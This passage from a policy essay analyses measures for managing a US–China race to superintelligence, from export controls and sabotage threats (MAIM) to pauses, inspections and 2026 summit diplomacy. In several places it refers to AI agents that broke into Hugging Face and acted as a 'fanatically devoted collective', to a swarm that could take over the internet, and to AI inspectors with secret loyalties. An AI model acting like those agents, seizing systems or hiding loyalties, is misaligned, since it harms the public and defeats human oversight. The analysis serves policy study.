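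The disclosure was also unequal, because the US government learned about the weaknesses before the public did. It could in principle use such knowledge to read the messages of foreign governments that were slow to replace the vulnerable cryptography. Nothing in the statement suggests that it planned to, but a Chinese official would have no way to check. Fortunately, the official wouldn't need to, because replacing the cryptography is the right response whether the warning is an act of goodwill or a late admission by a government that has been reading China's messages.

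## Which measures suit which problem, and where they collide

The cryptography warning could work between rivals because its recipients lacked only information. A warning achieves much less when rivals know about a danger but distrust each other, or when each hopes somebody else will pay for the precautions. It achieves nothing when they are arguing about who should lead. Choosing a measure therefore starts with working out why the actors have not acted.

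### Measures for a shared danger

If actors want to avoid the same disaster but don't know how likely it is or how to prevent it, they need evidence and research. Evidence changes a decision only if it moves the estimated risk far enough. The state that valued its own lead at 10 and a rival's safe lead at 6 would race at any chance of catastrophe below 25 per cent. If research raised its estimate from 5 to 20 per cent, its officials would be alarmed but would still race. They would stop if the estimate rose to 30 per cent, and start again if further research lowered it to 10 per cent.

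Some of the most important evidence may be impossible to collect safely. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They point out that nobody can run repeated large-scale tests of its later stages, because a failed test could be the disaster. Research on prevention has an advantage here, since a good method can protect even a developer whose estimate of the risk hasn't changed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that joint safety research might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail.

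Two governments that understand the danger may still race because each expects the other to cheat. Verification lets each see what the other is doing, and staged commitments limit how much either can lose at once. Suppose two states agree to shut ten data centres each, and each closure takes 3 units of value from the state that makes it and gives 5 to the other. If they shut all ten on the same day, a state that cheats by shutting none avoids losing 30 and still gains 50 from its rival's closures. If they shut one a month and stop at the first violation, a state that cheats in the first month avoids losing 3 but gives up a net gain of 2 in each of the other nine months, or 18 in total.

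Staging works less well towards the end, because a state that cheats in the last month has nothing more to lose. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, writes that rewards tend to work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. Staging also fails if a single stage is long enough for a state to win outright by cheating. If AI research ever produced three years' progress in four months, as Davidson thinks possible, a month of undetected cheating would yield about nine months of progress at the old rate.

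The first stage can be modest. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), supports a global compact in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). Its members would agree on minimum safeguards, joint responses and definitions of extreme risk. He thinks a shared sense of threat may be enough to get the United States and China to negotiate. That is plausible for a first meeting, but a compact without penalties does little about members who would rather leave burdensome precautions to others.

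Stopping free riders requires rules and penalties. In the earlier example of ten developers, each saved 2 by leaving the safety study to the others. A fine removes this temptation if its size times the chance of getting caught is more than 2. If inspectors catch half of those who don't pay, the fine has to be above 4. But no fine can take more than a company owns, and a company that expects superintelligence to make it very rich may accept the risk of bankruptcy.

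No authority above states can fine them, but states can exclude each other from something valuable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", whose name recalls President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from countries that stayed out. The threat of exclusion has little force against a country that can make its own chips. A club of technologically advanced states could also deepen global inequality, as critics have long said of the nuclear regime.

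### Measures for a dispute over shares

When actors disagree about who should get what, they need a division that both can accept, or less reason to fear a bad one.

Benefit sharing leaves the loser better off. In the invented game with two states, an enmity of 0.5 produces a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the states agree that the winner will share enough to lower the value of winning from 1 to 0.95 and raise the value of losing from 0.5 to 0.65. Enmity then falls to about 0.32, because losing is now worth 68 per cent as much as winning. The game becomes a trust dilemma, in which both can hold back.

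The winner may not keep a promise to share the benefits of AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends that countries outside the first project to develop AGI receive major benefits from it. Those countries would have less need to trust the project if some of the benefits arrived early, for example as access to current models. But sharing early could make a rival stronger, and the leader might come to regret it.

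A rival can also see an offer to share as an attempt to keep it behind. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international organisation a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. A study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Two nuclear cases are weak evidence about AI, but they suggest that a leader should not expect its rival to sign an agreement that removes its chance to catch up.

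Shared governance gives the parties a say in how a project uses its power. *AGI and World Government* favours a coalition of democracies in which each country has a fixed share of the votes, under an arrangement that expires on a set date. One vote per person would let the most populous members outvote the rest, and one vote per country would let a group of very small countries outvote the larger ones. The expiry date lets countries join without accepting their shares permanently. But when the arrangement expires, whoever physically controls the data centres may see no need to negotiate. China would also be outside such a coalition, so the main contest would remain.

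A guarantee to the loser is most valuable if the winner cannot withdraw it. A loser whose nuclear arsenal can survive an attack does not have to rely on the winner's goodwill, as it would with a promise of decent treatment. Mueller notes that a state can reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable to punishment, provided they believe they could do enough damage to deter it. He adds that reputations change slowly and that people believe actions over words when the two conflict. A government that promises restraint while racing as fast as it can should therefore expect few people to believe it.

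If the worry is that one person or project will hold too much power, the remedy is to divide that power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal auditors, plans for dealing with an internal power grab, and a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at every checkpoint and is separate from the people who manage that risk. The separation matters because a manager whose project must stop at a 5 per cent risk has a reason to report a lower figure. It achieves little if the same leader appoints both groups, or if AI systems that obey that leader do the auditing.

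### Export controls on chips

Governments can control AI chips more easily than ideas or data, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests. They conclude that limiting a group's chips greatly limits what it can do with AI.

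One proposal would require anyone selling advanced chips to have a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its own location by timing signals from known locations, and switch itself off in the wrong country. Alternatively, each chip could stop working unless it regularly received authorisation. These chip features would probably reduce smuggling without ending it.

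In principle, keeping chips from terrorists serves every state. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear material because a theft would have endangered both countries. Hendrycks and colleagues hope China will track its chips for similar reasons. But their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that secretly sends chips to China. A Chinese official would reasonably conclude that chip tracking is aimed at China as well as terrorists. The more Washington uses it against China, the more reason China has to build chips that nobody else can track, and those could eventually reach terrorists.

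Export controls are a weapon in the contest, and they may give the leader more time for safety. In *Racing to the precipice*, when everyone knows who is ahead, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, extending the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the safety level from 0.6 to 0.8. If the controls also raise enmity to 0.7, the safety level drops to 0.57, slightly lower than before the controls. Controls therefore make this race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity.

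The controls may not increase the lead much. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe judge that they appear too weak to prevent rough parity between the United States and China. Vaynman and Volpe say this in passing and rely mainly on the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, so their judgement doesn't show how far China would have got with unrestricted access. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

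American policy has not been consistent either. Washington tightened its export controls in 2022 and 2023 but has since loosened them repeatedly, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Frequent changes make the controls a poor bargaining tool, because China has little reason to make concessions for access it may soon lose or may get anyway.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

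Nuclear deterrence relies on the victim's ability to hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize, *V*, that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the victim's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize worth 1,020 to break even. A strike with a 10 per cent chance needs 9,100, so a well-protected arsenal is a strong deterrent. The paper assumes that the loser of an AI race cannot retaliate at all, because the winner dominates it in every field. If so, a state that wants to deter a bid for dominance must threaten to act before the bid succeeds.

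Hendrycks and colleagues propose such a threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*, calling it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence would escalate in steps, starting with espionage. It would then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, and then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies. The last two steps are missile strikes on those sites and wider hostilities.

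They believe that this threat already exists, because large AI projects are hard to protect. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a project that relied on one could cost several hundred billion dollars. To make the standoff more stable, they want governments to explain what would provoke each response, place data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The superpowers similarly limited missile defences in 1972, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might have been more willing to attack.

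MAIM could address both the shared danger and the contest, because a rival has reason to stop a project whether it is about to win or about to run out of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see another advantage in MAIM, since mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a race speeds them up.

The most detailed criticism comes from Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They observe that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while progress towards superintelligence may come in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated AI research is a suitable red line. They say most projections leave months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack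 could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies.

However, the proposed red line is unclear because automation also happens in steps. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the work AI agents already do in AI engineering may be an early stage of this automation.

Wildeford and Delaney also object that nobody may know who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because the threat is to ruin the project and anonymous sabotage ruins it just as well. They are right about the damage, but the early steps of the ladder are supposed to warn the rival. If a training run fails and the cause looks like faulty hardware, its owner will replace the hardware and carry on.

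A state might also race despite the threat. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that a state that obeys the threat loses its AI project, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even then, because protecting a project takes money away from research, and because a state has a reason to use safer methods if rivals threaten only the riskiest ones.

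The attacker faces risks too. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotaging a bid for total power is self-defence, and that norms will change as governments understand the stakes. Their argument may persuade Chinese leaders that an attack is justified, but it doesn't make the attack safer for them.

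Sabotage can work only if there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* identifies this as a key assumption behind destroying a rogue data centre. Better defences could make the standoff more dangerous, because if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missiles would be left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider that situation dangerously unstable.

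Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet is the closest precedent, but Iran kept enriching uranium despite the damage to its equipment. The case is therefore better evidence that sabotage can delay a project than that fear of sabotage deters a country from pursuing one.

Two of the three RAND critics have worked on alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons and make its AI industry harder to cripple, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The great advantage of resilience is that it requires no promise from a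 rival. But it conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining easy to wreck.

### Merging projects slows one race and concentrates power

If several companies are cutting corners to beat each other, a government could merge them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) says this would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could also restrain them, and competition gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and sell products that customers can trust.

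The effect on the race with China is less clear. A merged project could pool its chips and extend the American lead, which would give it more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But it could also lose time to bureaucracy. China might respond to the merger by combining its own projects, trying harder to steal the technology, or blockading Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it hard to order a pause.

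In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, when nobody knows any team's capability and *µ* is 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Merging them into two teams eliminates the risk if enmity stays the same, but if the merger frightens the other side so much that enmity rises to 1, the risk falls only to 50 per cent.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor able to recognise and expose its misconduct, and would be under less pressure to sell its best AI to anyone else. It would also work more closely with the government, so two centres of power that might have checked each other would become one. Officials could add protections, such as letting many companies sell services based on the project's models. But a monopoly could drop such a rule once it was powerful enough, whereas a company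 that competes for customers must keep serving them to survive.

The note tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because of the danger of a coup or a permanent dictatorship. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a national project for a different reason. They expect China to see a huge desert compound from space and attack it before the project could succeed.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Several governments could then monitor each other, though the paper acknowledges that bureaucracy and concentrated power are still serious worries. All these judgements rest on argument, since nobody has merged the leading AI companies.

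### A pause lowers the risk but freezes the ranking

A pause gives researchers time to make AI safer, but it also keeps the current leader ahead. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of the power that AI brings and its rival has 40. If they race, there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If they avoid catastrophe, one of them takes everything, and there is a 70 per cent chance that it is the leader. On average, racing would leave the leader with 56 per cent and the rival with 24. Both figures are less than they have now, so both should prefer a pause.

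Suppose the rival wrongly thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. It then values racing at 48 and rejects a freeze that leaves it with 40. The leader cannot fix this by offering a larger share, because it wants at least 56 itself and the two would together need 104 out of 100, so the rival's overconfidence has removed the bargaining range. The leader would also refuse the freeze if it put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent, because it would then value racing at 66.5, more than the 60 it already has.

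Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary pauses on other grounds. Supporters of a pause often want to stop when AI shows a dangerous skill such as hacking, but armed forces want that skill. Without verification, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret. These are good objections to a pause that relies on goodwill, but they are weaker against one with inspections and penalties.

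A pause on large projects may also become harder to enforce the longer it lasts. If researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, small projects that inspectors never had to watch could become dangerous.

### Open model weights spread power and misuse

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run, study and change the model. This makes it harder for one company or government to keep advanced AI to itself. Outsiders can also look for faults, and perhaps for secret loyalties, without asking the developer's permission.

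Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can never recall the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international ban on publishing models with abilities such as an expert virologist's. They consider public release potentially much worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than a major state to use a biological weapon.

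Open weights may spread the ability to do harm more evenly than they spread power. A country that wanted to replace millions of workers with AI would need enormous numbers of chips, so published weights would help it only if it already had them. A terrorist who wanted advice on making a virus might need to run just one copy of the model. The case for banning the publication of weights is therefore strong for models with dangerous biology skills, but much weaker for models without them, where secrecy mainly protects the developer's position.

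Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction on security, advising AI companies to protect their model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal staff, but not to try to keep out a superpower's best spies. Keeping them out would take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies. It would also raise the risk of escalation, since a rival that could no longer see into a project might fear the worst.

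### Inspections build trust but expose secrets

An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why governments have tolerated intrusive nuclear inspections. But civilian and military AI often run on the same models, so an inspector might have to examine code, training data and plans for how a system will be used. That could expose the secrets of a whole industry or army. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" of arms control, where a government cannot prove it is complying without revealing too much.

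They would rather have leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that makes military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by giving it special hardware or digital watermarks. This has a Cold War precedent. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s they had moved the missiles into underground silos for protection, which also made the two easy to tell apart.

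Labelling military AI might calm an arms race, but it would do less to prevent loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a commercial company, OpenAI, and a far more dangerous system could also come from a commercial company.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a site and report only whether its owner was following the rules. Unlike a human inspector, it would not retain other secrets it saw there. But both governments would have to trust the AI, and either might fear that the other had given it a secret loyalty.

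Inspections can also help an attacker. Mueller warns that openness may make a rival less hostile but better able to attack. A government that threatens sabotage should therefore expect more resistance to its requests for inspections.

### Solving alignment raises the value of winning

If developers learned to align superintelligence reliably, the most widely shared danger would mostly disappear, and the winner of the race could count on controlling what it had built. In the invented game, removing the risk of catastrophe makes mutual restraint worth 1 − 0.5*e* to each state and racing alone worth 1 − 0.1*e*. Racing is better whenever enmity (*e*) is above 0, so both states race.

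They are still better off than before. With an enmity of 1, each gets 0.5 from a race that cannot end in catastrophe, up from 0.35 in the original race. But the game leaves out war and coups, and both could become more likely. A trailing state that had hoped its rival's AI would fail now expects that AI to work, so it has a stronger reason to attack. A leader who wants to seize power at home can now use obedient AI to do it.

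Success could also make people careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this with nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence will never fail. An AI that seems aligned may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful systems that aren't.

Alignment still needs to be solved, because a catastrophe would be worse for almost everyone. But while a leader fears losing control, it has a selfish reason to slow down and may accept limits on its power in return for its rival's restraint. Once that fear is gone, it needs a deal less. Rivals should therefore try to agree on how to share the benefits, and on guarantees for the loser, before anyone knows how to build a superintelligence that reliably obeys its owner.

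### The measures compared

In the table, entries marked E rest mainly on experience with AI or a close precedent, and those marked A rest mainly on argument or a model. Even the E entries draw on only a few cases.

| Measure | Effect on shared risk | Effect on the contest | Conditions for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and safety research | Lowers it if developers act on the results (A) | Small for warnings, larger for methods that make AI more useful (E) | The findings are strong enough to change decisions |
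| Inspections and staged commitments | Lower it by making restraint less risky (E for nuclear weapons, A for AI) | Build trust but expose secrets and targets (A) | No single stage is long enough for a cheat to win |
| Common rules and penalties | Lower it by making carelessness expensive (A) | Small if the rules apply equally, larger if a club excludes rivals (A) | Inspectors catch violations, and violators have more to lose than to gain |
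| Benefit sharing and guarantees to the loser | Lower it indirectly by weakening the incentive to race (A) | Make defeat less frightening (A) | The winner cannot easily take them back |
| Chip export controls | Keep computing power from terrorists if major states cooperate (A) | May slow a rival without preventing rough parity (E) | The lead grows by a larger proportion than the hostility |
| Threat of sabotage | May delay a dangerous project (A) | May deter a bid for dominance or start a war (A) | Both sides recognise the red lines, and sabotage works without missiles |
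| Resilience | Limits the damage from attacks and smaller accidents, but not from an AI that nobody can stop (A) | Makes a rival's lead less threatening (A) | Industry accepts the cost |
| Merging projects | Reduces racing at home, with an unclear effect abroad (A) | Concentrates power (A) | Outsiders can enforce checks on the project |
| Pause | Lowers it while the pause lasts (A) | Freezes a ranking that a rival may reject (E for the Baruch Plan, A for AI) | Neither side overrates its chance of winning, and both can detect cheating |
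| Open model weights | Raise the risk of misuse (A) | Spread power, mostly to those who have chips (A) | The model lacks skills that could cause mass deaths |
| Solving alignment | Removes most of the danger of losing control (A) | Raises the value of winning (A) | Rivals agree on guarantees first |

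## What rivals have agreed in practice

Rivals should find it easier to agree on a danger that threatens them all than on which of them should lead. If so, they should reach agreements on shared dangers sooner than on relative power. This prediction can be checked against the long record of the United States and the Soviet Union, and against the shorter record on AI that the United States and China have been building since 2023.

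### Four Cold War cases

The Baruch Plan of June 1946 involved both a shared risk and a contest for power. Washington and Moscow both had reason to fear a world full of atomic bombs. But the plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the new international authority was running, while inspectors moved around the Soviet Union. It would also have stopped countries from using the United Nations veto to protect violators, and the veto was the Soviet Union's main defence in an organisation where it usually lost votes. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would give up their bombs first and work out the controls afterwards. Since only the United States had bombs, it alone would have had to disarm. Each order would have left the other side exposed in the meantime, and the two governments never found one that both could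 accept. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The hotline of 1963 dealt almost entirely with the shared danger. In the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to link their capitals by teleprinter. Neither had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the Americans used the link to explain that planes leaving their carriers in the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship. Schelling and others had suggested something similar before the missile crisis, when the common interest already existed, but the governments acted only after the crisis had frightened them.

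The accident measures agreement of September 1971 went further. Each country promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, which was also the purpose of the weapon locks the Americans had described to Moscow. Each would tell the other at once about an accident that might cause a nuclear explosion, and would give notice of missile tests that went beyond its own territory towards the other country. In 1970 Soviet negotiators had also suggested that the superpowers act jointly against any other nuclear country that launched a provocative attack, plainly meaning China. President Nixon was looking for an opening to Beijing, and his government refused, which left an agreement that gave neither side an advantage.

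The United States and the Soviet Union did not always give each other the warnings they had promised. In November 1979, a training scenario got into a live computer at the American air defence headquarters, and the screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain after the story appeared in the press. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missiles. The duty officer judged it a false alarm, and the outside world heard about it only in the 1990s.

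The accident agreement took 22 months from the start of talks in November 1969, but arguments in the same talks over how many missiles each side could have took nearly ten years to settle. Both countries wanted to limit an expensive arms race, but every way of counting favoured one side. The first agreement, in May 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at about 1,600 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. The Americans could accept the lower number because they had more bombers and were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, and the freeze limited neither. Moscow wanted to count American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, but Washington refused. Congress objected to the unequal totals and asked that any later treaty give the United States numbers no lower than the Soviet ones. The two leaders agreed in outline on equal totals in November 1974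 and signed a treaty in June 1979, but the US Senate never approved it.

One exception is the superpowers' agreement in May 1972 to limit their missile defences, which were clearly a matter of relative power. It came only eight months after the accident agreement. An equal limit suited both because the defences were expensive and an attacker could overwhelm them with more warheads. Each side could also check the other's compliance by satellite. So rivals can settle a dispute about power fairly quickly when the obvious split is acceptable to both and cheating is easy to detect.

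### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

Diplomacy on AI began with a very general statement. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The declaration mentioned the difficulty of controlling such models but imposed no obligations. Two weeks earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China.

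American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting was supposed to be about risk, but the two sides spent part of it on their contest for power, with the Americans complaining about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made more progress on a much narrower subject in Lima that November, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already promised this in 2022, so Washington gave up nothing. For China it was a new public commitment, but probably not a difficult one, since few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine.

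Experts also kept talking outside government. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a network of unofficial "Track Two" dialogues in which Americans and Chinese from think tanks and universities discuss the dangers they share.

### Three summits in 2026

AI was surprisingly absent when Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, according to a ChinaTechNews preview of their next meeting (*AI, trade, Taiwan and climate*, 2026). Over the following months, the American government talked about AI mainly as a race. In June Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who leads the talks with China, said America's "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By 9 September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming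 meeting*). Taken literally, that warning implies an enmity towards China close to 1.

Bessent sounded different a week later, when he told the news site Axios that the United States was open to talks on "avoiding shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 16 September 2026). He began the statement by saying that America was still the leader in AI. He expected the talks to cover both open and closed models.

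Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". Chinese state media reported only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI". China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held talks on AI in Geneva.

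*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump, meanwhile, told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington on 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China took the same position, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that the two countries should ensure that AI always develops under human control.

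At the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two announcements side by side, and they match closely except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, Trump's preferred term, and said that China had agreed to it, but the Chinese text called it the AI dialogue. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

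*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that none of this amounted to a formal AI agreement. In early October, Bessent said he still planned to propose the notification process and thought Beijing would accept it, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). The governments had therefore agreed to a channel before settling how to use it. Bessent said the talks had covered AI agents that nobody controls, and terrorists or criminals who use AI for cyber or biological attacks. The two states probably share both dangers.

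In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would be a bigger step than the incident channel, because tests of dangerous skills are riskier to share than incident reports.

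Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they held hands and hugged briefly, but that the big disputes over AI chips remained open. The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions.

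That same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new limits applied to data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. Bessent said the Chinese were ordering few of them because they were trying to build their own chips.

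Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, but an agreement that actually constrained the two armies would affect it. If one army's AI can choose targets in seconds and the other army waits ten minutes for an officer's approval, the army that waits may lose. A rule that made both wait would help whichever side was worse at automation. The presidents may have agreed so easily because the words "major" and "involved" leave commanders a lot of discretion.

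Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Anthropic and OpenAI published the cryptography warning of 5 December, so it shows little about what Washington would tell Beijing in private. If they had not published it, it might have been a good first test of the incident channel.

### The companies slow down, a little

The September diplomacy followed an unusual appeal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he argued that developers must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer. His second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet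 within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, with roughly the access of an employee, and check that it was keeping its safety promises. Banks sometimes have supervisors on the premises for the same reason. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Amodei said he was not proposing to stop training models.

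OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also scaled back the company's AI development that month. ABC News quotes his explanation that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." The word "American" leaves open what he would do about Chinese pressure. He told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Roytburg points out that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it is trapped in a race.

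On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made Anthropic's terms more precise. It proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version immediately. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic would also delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

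Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated what these measures would achieve in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. For the first two rows, he assumes that the waiting period applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
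|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimated that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly low. Most of the research continues while the training run is on hold. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't see the plan as a great sacrifice.

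Fear of China strongly influenced these terms. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the world, and he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving America's lead. In the second essay he still rejected a pause, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

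The size of a country's lead limits how long it can slow down alone. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and lose a month of their lead for every month of delay. A two-week delay would use up about a twentieth of the lead, a two-month delay more than a fifth, and a two-year delay all of it unless China slowed down too. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead, and that a deal with China is therefore probably necessary. He thinks the United States should pause first, to gain time and show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he thinks American developers should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

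Others objected from the opposite direction. Their common complaint was that a slowdown would help China, as the title of Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) puts it. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard reasonably asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. If the danger were judged to be smaller, American companies would have less to fear from losing part of their lead and could slow down for longer.

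### Shared dangers, or just cheap promises?

The prediction has been fairly accurate so far, but there is a simpler explanation for most of the record. Governments may sign any agreement that requires them to give up little. Sorting the cases by how much governments would have to give up, as well as by subject, helps to compare the two explanations.

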